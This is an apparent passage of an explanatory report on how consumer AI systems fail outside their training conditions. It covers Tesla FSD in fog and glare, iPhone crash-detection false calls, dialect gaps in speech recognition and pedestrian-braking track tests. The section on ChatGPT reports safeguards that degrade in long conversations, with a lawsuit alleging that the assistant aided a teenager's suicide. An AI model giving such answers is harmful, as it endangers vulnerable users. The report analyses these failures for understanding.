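The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The Office of Senator Markey points out that if a crash destroys the equipment that transmits data from the car, Tesla's automatic reporting receives nothing, so the most severe crashes are the most likely to be missing. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

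None of these numbers is a crash rate. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles its cars have driven in each mode since July 2024, but calculating a rate for low visibility would require the miles driven in glare, fog and dust.

### The questions to Tesla

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, is the most revealing public document about how Tesla's monitor works. In it, NHTSA says that in 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asks why, and what tests Tesla did on whether drivers would still recognise the need to step in. The change is what one would expect from the false-alarm calculation, and Tesla made it in the same year that it began work on better detection. Tesla may, however, have had good evidence that a loud alert annoyed drivers without helping them.

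NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real cases. It requests the thresholds and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

It also asks how many images of fog, glare and dust were in the training and test sets for both. The question implies that the monitors are trained classifiers. If so, distribution shift can affect them too, and a kind of haze rare in their training data could cause the monitor and the perception system to fail at once.

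The agency counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it. Without this window, the agency would not count a crash if the system switched itself off a second before impact.

On the day it sent this letter, NHTSA closed its 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The two decisions suggest that the agency considers missing alarms more dangerous than needless braking, at least in these cars. False alarms are still harmful, because they also teach drivers to ignore real ones.

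Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on false detections and on past changes to the system. There is no known public copy of the answers, and no known recall or decision to close the case.

### Slowing down, stopping and refusing to engage

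A monitor improves safety only if the car or the driver then does something useful. The mildest response is to slow down until the car can stop within the distance its sensors cover. Suppose the software takes half a second to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The highest safe speed *v* for a detection distance *D* follows from:

D = 0.5v + v² / 14

If the cameras can detect an obstacle 40 metres away, the car can travel at up to about 73 km/h and still stop in time. If fog halves the detection distance to 20 metres, the limit falls to about 49 km/h. At 120 km/h, the car needs 96 metres to stop.

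This response suits conditions that worsen gradually, and a false alarm delays the trip only slightly. But the software must estimate how far the cameras can still detect things, which is harder than noticing that the picture is poor. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its maximum detection distances in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. A car that slows sharply on a freeway also risks being hit from behind, particularly if the sun is in the following driver's eyes too. In its version 15 release notes, reported by Teslarati, Tesla claims better "speed handling" in bad weather but gives no figures.

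Stopping keeps the car from driving into something but makes it an obstacle to other traffic. The people who died in Arizona and Kanagawa were standing near vehicles that had stopped on fast roads. Pulling onto the shoulder is better if there is one, but the car has to find it with the same impaired cameras. Pulling over can also cause harm, as when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman while trying to do so.

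The manufacturer can also prevent the system from engaging outside the conditions it was designed for. This works well for conditions the car can check beforehand, such as whether it is on a mapped road, but less well for glare, which can appear when the road bends. By then the system is already driving, so it has to slow down, stop or hand control to the driver.

Tesla sets such limits for some functions. Its Automatic Collision Evasion, released in September 2026, can switch FSD on to steer around a hazard when braking alone may not be enough. According to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026), it works only on highways, below 85 mph, when the road is not slippery and the car detects no pedestrians or cyclists. Like many such limits, the last condition has a weakness, because the software will treat it as met if the perception system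 has missed a pedestrian.

Tesla has publicly rejected narrow limits for FSD. NHTSA quotes a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to someone who had written that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency has asked whether the examples it collected match what the system can do. It also asks in which conditions FSD stays on, in which it switches off and which it cannot recognise. A wider operating range makes safety depend more on the monitor, but it isn't necessarily unsafe. A car that drives acceptably in light fog should probably not switch off at the first sign of it.

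### Handing over to the driver

A driver assistance product usually responds by alerting the driver. Whether this works depends partly on distance. At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres per second and needs about 79 metres to stop at the same braking rate. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs another 50 metres, so the alert has to come at least 3.9 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. A driver who first has to look up and work out what is happening may need 4 seconds to react, so the alert has to come 6.4 seconds ahead, when the obstacle is more than 200 metres away. If fog limits detection to 100 metres, neither driver can stop in time even if the alert is immediate, so the car has to slow down as well as hand over control.

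In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the alert came immediately before impact, which left the driver no useful time to react. The agency has asked Tesla for a timeline showing when fog or glare first comes into view and when the software detects it, alerts the driver and switches off.

Glare from low sun can blind the cameras and the driver at the same time, which makes the driver a less useful backup. In Arizona, the driver could not see well either, according to the police. An earlier alert could still have prompted the driver to slow down, which does not require a clear view.

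In other cases, the driver may have a clear view and not realize that the car's cameras don't. People are poor at judging what a camera records, and smooth steering gives them no sign of a problem. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene.

The evidence on how well drivers supervise is mixed. Drivers braked in time at some of the railway crossings, but Uber's operator in Tempe, a trained professional, looked away for about five seconds shortly before the crash. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed stretch of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. Its driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), but investigators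 have not confirmed that FSD was active. If he was right, the cabin camera also failed to keep him awake or stop the car. Because crash records leave out most successful interventions, such cases don't show how often supervision fails.

Tesla's instructions conflict with its publicity. Its manual requires constant attention, and the cabin camera partly enforces this. But when a user asked whether he could text while a recent version was driving, Musk answered yes, "depending on context of surrounding traffic". NHTSA's head of defect investigations wrote to Tesla about a function that promoted FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy, warning that such drivers might be unable to supervise the system (Topka, 2025).

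According to the release notes for version 15, the camera can now track attention in more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses, but monitoring is now less strict in the settings for faster driving. Drivers need to respond earlier when the car is going faster, so looser monitoring is hard to justify on safety grounds unless Tesla has evidence that the software needs less help in those settings.

### Cameras alone or cameras with radar and lidar

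Critics blame many of these failures on Tesla's decision to rely on cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* says that glare, fog and dust leave such a system "essentially blind". That is too strong as a general claim, since cameras usually still record something in these conditions, but radar and lidar do handle some of them better. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and dust far better than visible light does and are unaffected by the sun. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark and handles low sun better than a camera, but fog and dust scatter its pulses too.

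Musk's main argument for using cameras alone is that different sensors give conflicting readings, and the software then has to choose which to use. A hypothetical example illustrates why this is a real difficulty. Suppose cameras miss 1 hazard in 1,000 and cause 1 false braking every 10,000 miles, while radar misses 1 hazard in 100 and causes 10 over the same distance, and that their errors are independent.

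| Rule | Hazards missed | False brakings in 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Brake if either reports a hazard | 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| Brake only if both report it | 11 in 1,000 | Almost none |

Adding radar can make the car much better at avoiding hazards but much worse at avoiding false alarms, or the reverse, depending on the rule for combining radar and camera signals. A company that found its radar unreliable could reasonably conclude that cameras alone were better in ordinary conditions.

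If fog makes the cameras miss half of all hazards while radar still misses 1 in 100, braking when either detects a hazard reduces the misses from 1 in 2 to 1 in 200. The software should therefore rely more on radar when the cameras are impaired, which requires it to detect the impairment. Radar helps with this, because a vehicle that appears on radar but not in the camera image is a sign that the cameras are missing things.

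The further crashes that Tesla's answers revealed are a fairly strong argument for radar, because FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead in every one of them, and vehicles reflect radar well. The argument is weaker for pedestrians, who reflect it less well. Having radar also does not ensure that the software uses it properly. Tesla's cars still had radar in January 2018, when one hit the fire truck in Culver City, and Uber's vehicle had both radar and lidar. But leaving out radar did not end complaints about phantom braking. NHTSA's letter about 758 such complaints came a year after Tesla began leaving it out, though some of those complaints may have been about older cars that had radar.

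In the document that closed the first stage of the investigation, NHTSA notes that in April 2025 Tesla announced a "breakthrough" called direct photon counting, which the company said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The term presumably means that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, which could preserve faint contrasts that ordinary image processing discards. It could not restore detail where the sun has driven the sensor to its maximum reading, and it would help less in thick fog, which scatters the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's tests and for a list of the cars and software versions that use the method.

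One of Tesla's own documents, "Radar Saves Us", may bear on the dispute. Tesla gave it to NHTSA during the first stage of the investigation. The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the emails, test records and reports behind it. Its contents are not public, and the title could refer to anything from a general argument for keeping radar to a single incident in which radar helped. A comparison of the same software with and without radar in glare and fog would be more useful evidence. NHTSA has asked for any tests in poor visibility that Tesla ran before or after it stopped using radar in 2021.

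## The same failure in other consumer products

Most of the evidence about Tesla's software is in records that only Tesla and NHTSA can read. Phones, dictation software and chat assistants also fail in conditions that differ from their training data. Their failures are often easier to study because outsiders can count the errors or the makers have described them.

### Crash detection on roller coasters and ski slopes

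In September 2022 Apple introduced crash detection on the iPhone 14 and its new watches, to call for help when an owner can't call after a serious car crash. MacRumors (2023) reports that Apple trained its motion algorithms on more than a million hours of driving and crash records. The algorithm combines changes in speed and air pressure, the force of the impact and the sound level, according to an Apple interview quoted in RideApart's *Apple iPhone Crash Detection Is Calling 911 About Rollercoasters*. When it detects a severe crash, the device shows an alert for 10 seconds, then sounds an alarm and vibrates for another 10. If the owner still hasn't responded, it calls the emergency services.

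A roller coaster also moves fast, brakes sharply and makes a lot of noise. Between 18 September and 9 October 2022, the emergency centre in Warren County, Ohio, received 12 calls from iPhones whose owners were on a roller coaster, according to *WCPO* (2022). Ski season produced many more. In one weekend, Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated calls from four ski areas, and none was an emergency, according to iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing*. A sheriff in Minnesota counted 155 false calls from 1 December onwards, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

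A false call is the opposite error to missing a pedestrian, but the cause is similar. In driving data, a sudden stop from high speed with a hard knock nearly always means a crash. On a ski slope, the same readings usually mean that someone has fallen and will get up again. If the readings are the same, this is concept shift, and training on recordings of ski falls would help only if the software also used another input, such as the phone's location. If the readings differ in ways the software had not learned, this is covariate shift, and the recordings alone might be enough.

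Dispatchers noticed the problem before many of the phones' owners did. Skiers in thick clothing often miss the alert, and many did not know their phones were calling, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. The errors were also rare for any one person. If Summit County's 71 calls came from a hypothetical 70,000 days of skiing with a compatible device, an owner who skis ten days a year would cause about one false call in a century.

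Apple adjusted Crash Detection in two 2022 updates, iOS 16.1.2 and watchOS 9.2, and sent four employees to observe Summit County's dispatchers for a day, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Yet Another Report About iPhone 14's Crash Detection Feature* (2023). It changed the feature again in February 2023 with iOS 16.3.1, according to The Verge's *Apple's once again trying to optimize the iPhone's Crash Detection feature*. Apple told Entrepreneur that its updates had reduced mistaken detections, though only owners who install them benefit.

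That June, dancing at the Bonnaroo music festival caused a fivefold increase in false emergency calls, according to the OECD's *Apple Crash Detection AI Triggers Surge of False 911 Calls* (2023), an AI-written summary of news reports. Either many of those phones lacked the updates, or Apple's changes for skiing did not work for dancing.

Dispatchers told Android Authority that they very rarely saw the problem with Android devices, some of which had offered crash detection earlier. False calls on this scale were therefore probably avoidable. But fewer Android owners may have had the feature, or the Android version may have needed stronger evidence before calling, which would also make it miss more real crashes. Apple says its version has helped save several lives.

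### Speech recognition and dialect

Speech recognition converts audio to text for dictation, captions and voice assistants. Here the condition that differs is the speaker. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They took 2,141 short clips from each group, matched them by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length, and compared the software's transcripts with human ones. They measured the word error rate:

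WER = (S + D + I) / N

*S* is the number of words the software replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added and *N* the number the person said.

Every service made more errors transcribing Black speakers than white speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had an error rate of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had 45% and 23%. The gap was much wider among the worst transcripts. Averaged across the five services, 23% of the Black speakers' clips had an error rate above 50%, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

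The gap must have come mainly from how the words sounded. When the researchers compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, the error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers. Unfamiliar words could not explain the gap, because at least 98% of the words each group used were in the services' vocabularies. Grammar probably couldn't either, since the Black speakers' sentences were slightly easier for three public language models to predict.

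On those phrases, Apple's error rates were 28% for Black speakers and 12% for white speakers. If errors affected each word independently, the service would get a five-word phrase entirely right 19% of the time for Black speakers and 53% for white speakers. Real errors tend to cluster, which would raise both figures.

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the companies had probably trained their models on too little audio from Black speakers. They had no access to the training data, but their results fit this explanation. Errors increased as speakers used more features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak to varying degrees. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few of these features, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

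Some of the gap may have come from the recordings. The white speakers were all in California and the Black speakers all in the eastern United States, and one set of interviews was originally on cassette tape. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024) found that differences in recording practice among the Black speakers' interviews significantly affected accuracy. It also confirmed that the dialect itself caused errors. Further training improved accuracy somewhat, which suggests that training data was part of the problem.

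The closest replication with commercial services, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), avoids the regional difference because all its speakers came from Washington State. It tested services from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on people reading words aloud in the same short sentence. Apple's, Amazon's and Google's services did worse on Black speakers, while IBM's had the same error rate for both groups. The study included only four speakers from each ethnic group, and its tests date from 2022, though it appeared in October 2025.

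Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine newer speech recognition models that anyone can download, rather than commercial services. They used about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. All nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group, though for one model the difference from white speakers was small enough to be due to chance.

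| Test | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, interviews | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Koenecke and colleagues, identical phrases | 19.4% | 9.6% | 9.8 points | 2.0 |
| Scott and colleagues, word lists | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 1.3 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, most accurate model | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

The best recent model, in the last row, gets far fewer words wrong for everyone. The difference in error rates between Black and white speakers is smaller than before, but the ratio is larger, with three times as many errors for Black speakers. Comparing the rows doesn't show progress over time, because some tests used interviews and others used reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe.

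Testing many models on the same recordings is a better guide to progress. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 this way, comparing accents instead of racial groups. The gap between standard and minority accents narrowed reliably on only two of eight sets of recordings. On one set, a Meta model's error rate for Ugandan speakers was 65 percentage points higher than an earlier OpenAI model's. The developers could easily have overlooked such setbacks, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations they reported for these systems accounted for varied accents.

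Companies have worked on the problem. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, by Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon's Alexa division, describes ways to find groups of speakers whose speech the software recognizes poorly and improve its accuracy for them. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) cites a partnership with Howard University, a historically Black university, to improve speech technology for Black voices. It is unclear how much the commercial services have improved since 2022, because the later tests mostly cover other models.

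### A chat assistant in long conversations

In August 2025, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, were suing OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had assisted in his suicide. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. The statement describes a general weakness and does not establish what happened in Raine's case.

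OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse instructions for self-harm and to respond supportively. The company did not say how long the conversations in that training were, but if most were short, a very long one would be out of distribution. Length could also matter because the model processes the earlier conversation, including its own answers, before each reply, so one poor answer can make another more likely. A car's earlier mistakes don't affect its camera's view of fog in this way.

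OpenAI also said that some harmful content got through because the software meant to block it underestimated how serious it was. The company said it was adjusting the blocking thresholds, which involves the same trade-off with false alarms as in a car.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 3 October 2025, about five weeks after its statement. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also claimed the model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

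Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced that further changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If this means the share of safe responses rose by half, it was at most 67% before, so OpenAI must have used a harder test than the one behind the 95% figure, or a different model. OpenAI says it designed the new test around challenging cases in which the risk became clear only gradually. None of these figures measures how often the safeguards fail in actual use.

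This case is a less clear example of the same failure than the other two. ChatGPT also worked in common conditions and failed in less common ones, but it isn't known whether a lack of long conversations in its training data caused this.

### Who notices, who is harmed and how quickly makers respond

People who dictate a message can correct the wrong words, but they have no way to see that the software makes fewer errors for someone else, so it took a study to measure the gap. *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that such errors still made African American users feel "othered".

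Speech recognition can also harm people who never chose to use it. Koenecke and colleagues mention employers who use it to assess job interviews and courts that use it to transcribe proceedings. In *Decoding disparities*, a study of conversations between patients and home-care nurses, the most accurate service had an average word error rate of 59%. A doctor who read only a transcript from that service could not tell which words the patient had said.

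False crash-detection calls mainly burden dispatchers and rescuers. The sheriff of Grand County, Colorado, told KUNC (2023) that the calls took up time but had not affected dispatch operations. His dispatchers could often tell when a call was false, and then did not call back unless something else suggested trouble. This is reasonable, but an unconscious skier wouldn't answer either, so a screening mistake could delay a real rescue.

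A person in crisis may be unable to notice that a chat assistant has stopped responding safely, and usually nobody else is in the conversation. A pedestrian whom a car fails to recognise can do even less about the error than any of these people. They did not buy the car, can't switch the software off and may learn of the mistake too late to move.

Makers are also more likely to hear about some of these errors than others. Apple heard from sheriffs whose staff had counted the calls, whereas people who narrowly avoid being hit by a car rarely know what software it was running. Companies seldom report such problems themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

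Companies usually take longer to find a correction that works than to send it out. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for all its users at once, and a company that runs speech recognition on its own servers can do the same. Apple can send updates to phones and watches, as Tesla does to cars, though some owners install them late. But Apple needed at least two attempts at a correction within five months, and OpenAI was still improving its safeguards nine months after its first statement. In speech recognition, a large gap remained in most of the models tested six years after the 2020 study.

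## What track tests with dummies reveal

Outsiders can also drive a car towards a dummy on a closed track to measure its errors before anyone gets hurt. Most such tests cover automatic emergency braking, the backup that works while a person drives, rather than driver assistance such as FSD.

### A braking test step by step

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes a typical test, which AAA, the American motoring organisation, ran on straight, dry asphalt at an airport in Shafter, California. The dummy is 180 cm tall, has legs that swing as if it were walking, and stands on a low robotic platform. Its surface reflects radar and infrared light much as a person does.

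A driver holds the car at 40 km/h in the middle of the lane. The dummy starts 4 metres to the side of the car's centre line, reaches a walking pace of 5 km/h within the first metre and crosses at a right angle. The platform receives the car's position by radio and times the crossing so that the middle of the bumper hits the dummy unless the car slows. By these figures, the dummy starts to move about 3.6 seconds before impact, when the car is 40 metres away.

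The driver keeps a foot on the accelerator until the car gives a collision warning, lifts it within half a second and then does nothing more. A sensor on the brake pedal confirms that the driver doesn't brake. AAA repeats any run in which the car strays more than 1.6 km/h from the set speed, or the dummy more than 10 cm from its path, during the last five seconds. Each car makes at least five valid runs in each condition. At night the car uses its low beams, and there are no street lamps.

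AAA records whether the car warned the driver, whether it braked, and whether it hit the dummy, along with the speed of any impact. It does not set a pass mark.

### Which crossings the official tests include

NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) added pedestrian braking to the agency's consumer tests from the 2026 model year. In four of the six scenarios, the dummy crosses the lane. An adult walks from the right in two of these, timed to meet different parts of the bumper. In the third, an adult runs from the left, and in the fourth, a child runs out from behind an obstruction. In the remaining two scenarios, an adult either stands in the lane facing away from the car or walks along the lane.

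The car's speed rises from 10 to 60 km/h in steps of 10 km/h. That makes 36 runs in daylight and 34 in the dark, where the child scenario ends at 40 km/h. The car gets one run at each speed, and if it touches the dummy once, it fails for that lighting condition. If the runs were independent, even a car with a 98% chance of avoiding the dummy on each run would have only about a 48% chance of passing the daylight set.

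NHTSA's list of test parameters does not include a crosswalk. The dummy crosses the lane, so the test is closer to this report's main example than one might expect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, also uses an adult crossing the road and a child running out from behind two parked cars. Vehicle Service Pros' *Latest safety tech on vehicles aims to protect pedestrians* summarises these scenarios without mentioning a crosswalk. IIHS and Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, also test at night, and Euro NCAP has a child emerge from behind parked cars too. Under Euro NCAP's 2017 rules, a car could earn partial credit for slowing down at test speeds up to 40 km/h, whereas NHTSA requires it to miss the dummy completely.

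A test track differs greatly from a street, even when neither has a crosswalk. The dummy is often the only upright object near the car's path, so the perception system has little to confuse it with, except in the child scenarios, which add parked cars or another obstruction. The car also needs to react only in the last second or two. Uber's software failed at an earlier task, forecasting over several seconds where a woman with a bicycle was going. Its car was travelling at 70 km/h, faster than in any of NHTSA's pedestrian runs.

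A car that fails NHTSA's consumer tests can still go on sale. But NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) makes pedestrian braking compulsory on new light vehicles and gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

### AAA's tests of 2019

AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) covers four midsize saloons of that year. In daylight at 20 mph (32 km/h), the Toyota Camry avoided an adult dummy in all five runs and the Honda Accord in three. The Chevrolet Malibu and the Tesla Model 3 hit it every time. The Tesla displayed a warning in each run but was still going at least 27 km/h when it hit the dummy.

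The Camry did not repeat its perfect score in other conditions. In its single run at 30 mph, it neither warned nor braked. When the car was traveling at 20 mph and a child dummy ran out from between two parked cars, the Camry hit the dummy in all four runs, again without a warning. The single failure at 30 mph could be chance, but four failures in four runs with the child dummy are much harder to explain that way.

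Only the Accord avoided the child dummy, in two of its five runs. The Tesla hit it in all five and barely slowed. None of the four cars slowed for an adult dummy crossing just after they turned right. AAA also found the systems ineffective at night.

AAA acknowledged that the owner's manuals warned about several of the harder scenarios, and that these scenarios would challenge an attentive driver too. The child dummy, for example, came into view only 1.5 to 2 seconds before impact. But an emergency system is meant for situations that a driver may not handle in time, so its performance in them matters.

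### The 2025 retest

Six years later AAA tested newer versions of the same four models. In 2019 the cars had hit the dummy in all 16 night runs without warning or braking. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20. The table gives the number of runs out of five in which each car avoided the dummy. The high-visibility clothing was the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands that American road workers wear.

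| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The cars' results varied widely around the 60% average. In five identical night runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Accord missed it by more than a metre twice, hit it at reduced speed once and drove into it at full speed twice. Small differences between the cars may be due to chance, since a car that hits the dummy in one run out of four on average has about a 24% chance of missing it five times in a row.

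In all five daytime runs with ordinary clothing, the Tesla warned the driver when it was 24 to 27 metres from the dummy, but its emergency braking never came on. Only regenerative braking slowed the car, as the electric motor does when the driver lifts off the accelerator. AAA writes that this was sufficient to avoid an impact, but that can't be right for two of the runs, in which the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

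In the other three runs, the car missed the dummy by 14 to 22 cm. The car never slowed harder than 0.2 g, and at that rate it would have needed about 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h. It had at most 27 metres, so the dummy must have walked clear just before the car arrived.

At night the Tesla applied its emergency brakes only when it was 2.4 to 4 metres from the dummy. A car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 6 metres to stop, even when braking at about 1.03 g, as the Tesla did. The Tesla still stopped in time in four runs because it had been slowing since the driver responded to the warning. The Camry began braking 12 to 14 metres from the dummy.

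AAA's test drivers lifted their foot off the accelerator within half a second. According to research cited in AAA's earlier report, a distracted driver takes 0.75 to 1.15 seconds. With such a driver, the Model 3 would probably have hit the dummy more often, unless its software brakes earlier when the car is not already slowing down.

AAA did not repeat the child scenario, the right turn or the higher speed in 2025. Its two reports therefore show an improvement for an adult crossing at night, but they don't show whether cars improved in the daytime scenarios where the 2019 cars did worst.

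### Reflective clothing

In January 2025, nine months before AAA's retest, IIHS published a study in which clothing made a large difference. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h in the dark toward an adult dummy crossing on a crosswalk from either side of the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The researchers also varied the crosswalk lighting from none to 20 lux, the level federal guidance recommends.

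With their low beams on, the cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of 55 runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59, but the Subaru Forester hit it in only one of 53. The next table, with figures from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows the average percentage by which the Honda and the Mazda each slowed before reaching the dummy.

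| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

In another case of covariate shift, neither car slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips, which help human drivers because they outline the movement of a walking body. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have perceived the strips as separate pieces and not as a complete human form, but they had no access to the software and call the cause unclear.

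The collision rates depend on which clothes and lighting the researchers chose, and the researchers stopped testing a condition early once a car had clearly failed or succeeded in it, so the rates don't measure the chance of hitting a real pedestrian at night. The more useful result is that the Forester handled nearly every condition, which makes it hard to argue that the task was beyond the technology of 2023.

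The study left open whether real work clothes would cause the same problem, because its strips were on black fabric and road workers wear bright colours. In AAA's retest at night, the Accord responded to the dummy in three of five runs when it wore ordinary clothes and in none of five when it wore high-visibility clothes. The other three cars did as well or better when the dummy wore high-visibility clothes. So at least one recent car has this weakness, which affects the people who most often work in the road, but not all systems share it.

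### The benchmark that the Model Y passed

On 7 May 2026, Shepardson reported for Reuters that Tesla's 2026 Model Y was the first vehicle to pass NHTSA's new driver assistance tests. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* limits the result to cars built on or after 12 November 2025. These cars passed the four new tests, which cover pedestrian braking, lane keeping, blind spot warning and blind spot intervention. They also passed the four older tests, which cover collision warnings, two forms of automatic braking for vehicles ahead, and lane departure warning.

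This is a substantial result if the car met the published criteria. One of the daylight conditions, an adult walking across the path of a car traveling at 40 km/h, is nearly the same as the test in which AAA's Model 3 hit the dummy twice in five runs. The two results are compatible, because AAA tested a different model and finished before the Model Y's qualifying build date. Tesla may have improved the braking in between. A car can also pass a single run in a condition where it sometimes fails.

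NHTSA awards separate credit for pedestrian braking in daylight and in darkness, but it did not specify in its announcement which the Model Y earned. The difference matters because most of the cars in the AAA and IIHS tests performed poorly at night.

The pass also doesn't apply to FSD, even though the agency calls these "driver assistance" tests. They measure functions that step in when a driver is about to make a mistake, not whether FSD notices a person at the kerb, predicts that she will cross and slows down early. Shepardson also mentions NHTSA's separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which doesn't contradict the pass, since the pedestrian runs include no fog, dust or low sun.

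Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA’s new ADAS tests* credits Tesla for passing but argues that the tests cover only the basics. That fairly describes the scenarios, though passing every run without any contact is not easy.

NHTSA's pedestrian tests also have no check for false alarms, such as a dummy that walks up to the lane and stops. Its tests of automatic braking behind other vehicles do include one, a run over a steel plate in the road during which the car must not brake hard. Without a similar check, a car that braked for every shape near the road could pass the pedestrian tests, even though it would often brake needlessly in ordinary driving.

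A later software update could also make the braking better or worse, and buyers couldn't tell from the original check mark.

### Training for the test

Manufacturers know the scenarios in advance. IIHS gave them its protocol before it released its first pedestrian ratings in 2019, according to Vehicle Service Pros. The aim is to get manufacturers to build cars that brake in those situations, so they need to know the standard beforehand.

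Software can become good at stopping for test dummies but not for real pedestrians, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose engineers try each new version against the standard dummy, keep the versions that stop and adjust the thresholds of those that don't. After enough rounds, they have fitted the software to that dummy, in those clothes, at those speeds. The track test has then become part of the training, so it no longer works as a held-out test.

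Kidd and Spivey warn that the dummy's standard specification "may encourage narrow design" and recommend testing with more kinds of clothing. Their results are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. IIHS had earlier rated the CR-V "advanced" for night-time braking, in a test where the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. In the study, the CR-V failed to slow for any of the reflective outfits. But with low beams and no street lighting, it also failed to slow for plain black clothes, which are close to the standard ones, so unfamiliar clothing can't be the whole explanation. Reflective material might also dazzle a camera at night, regardless of how the software was trained.

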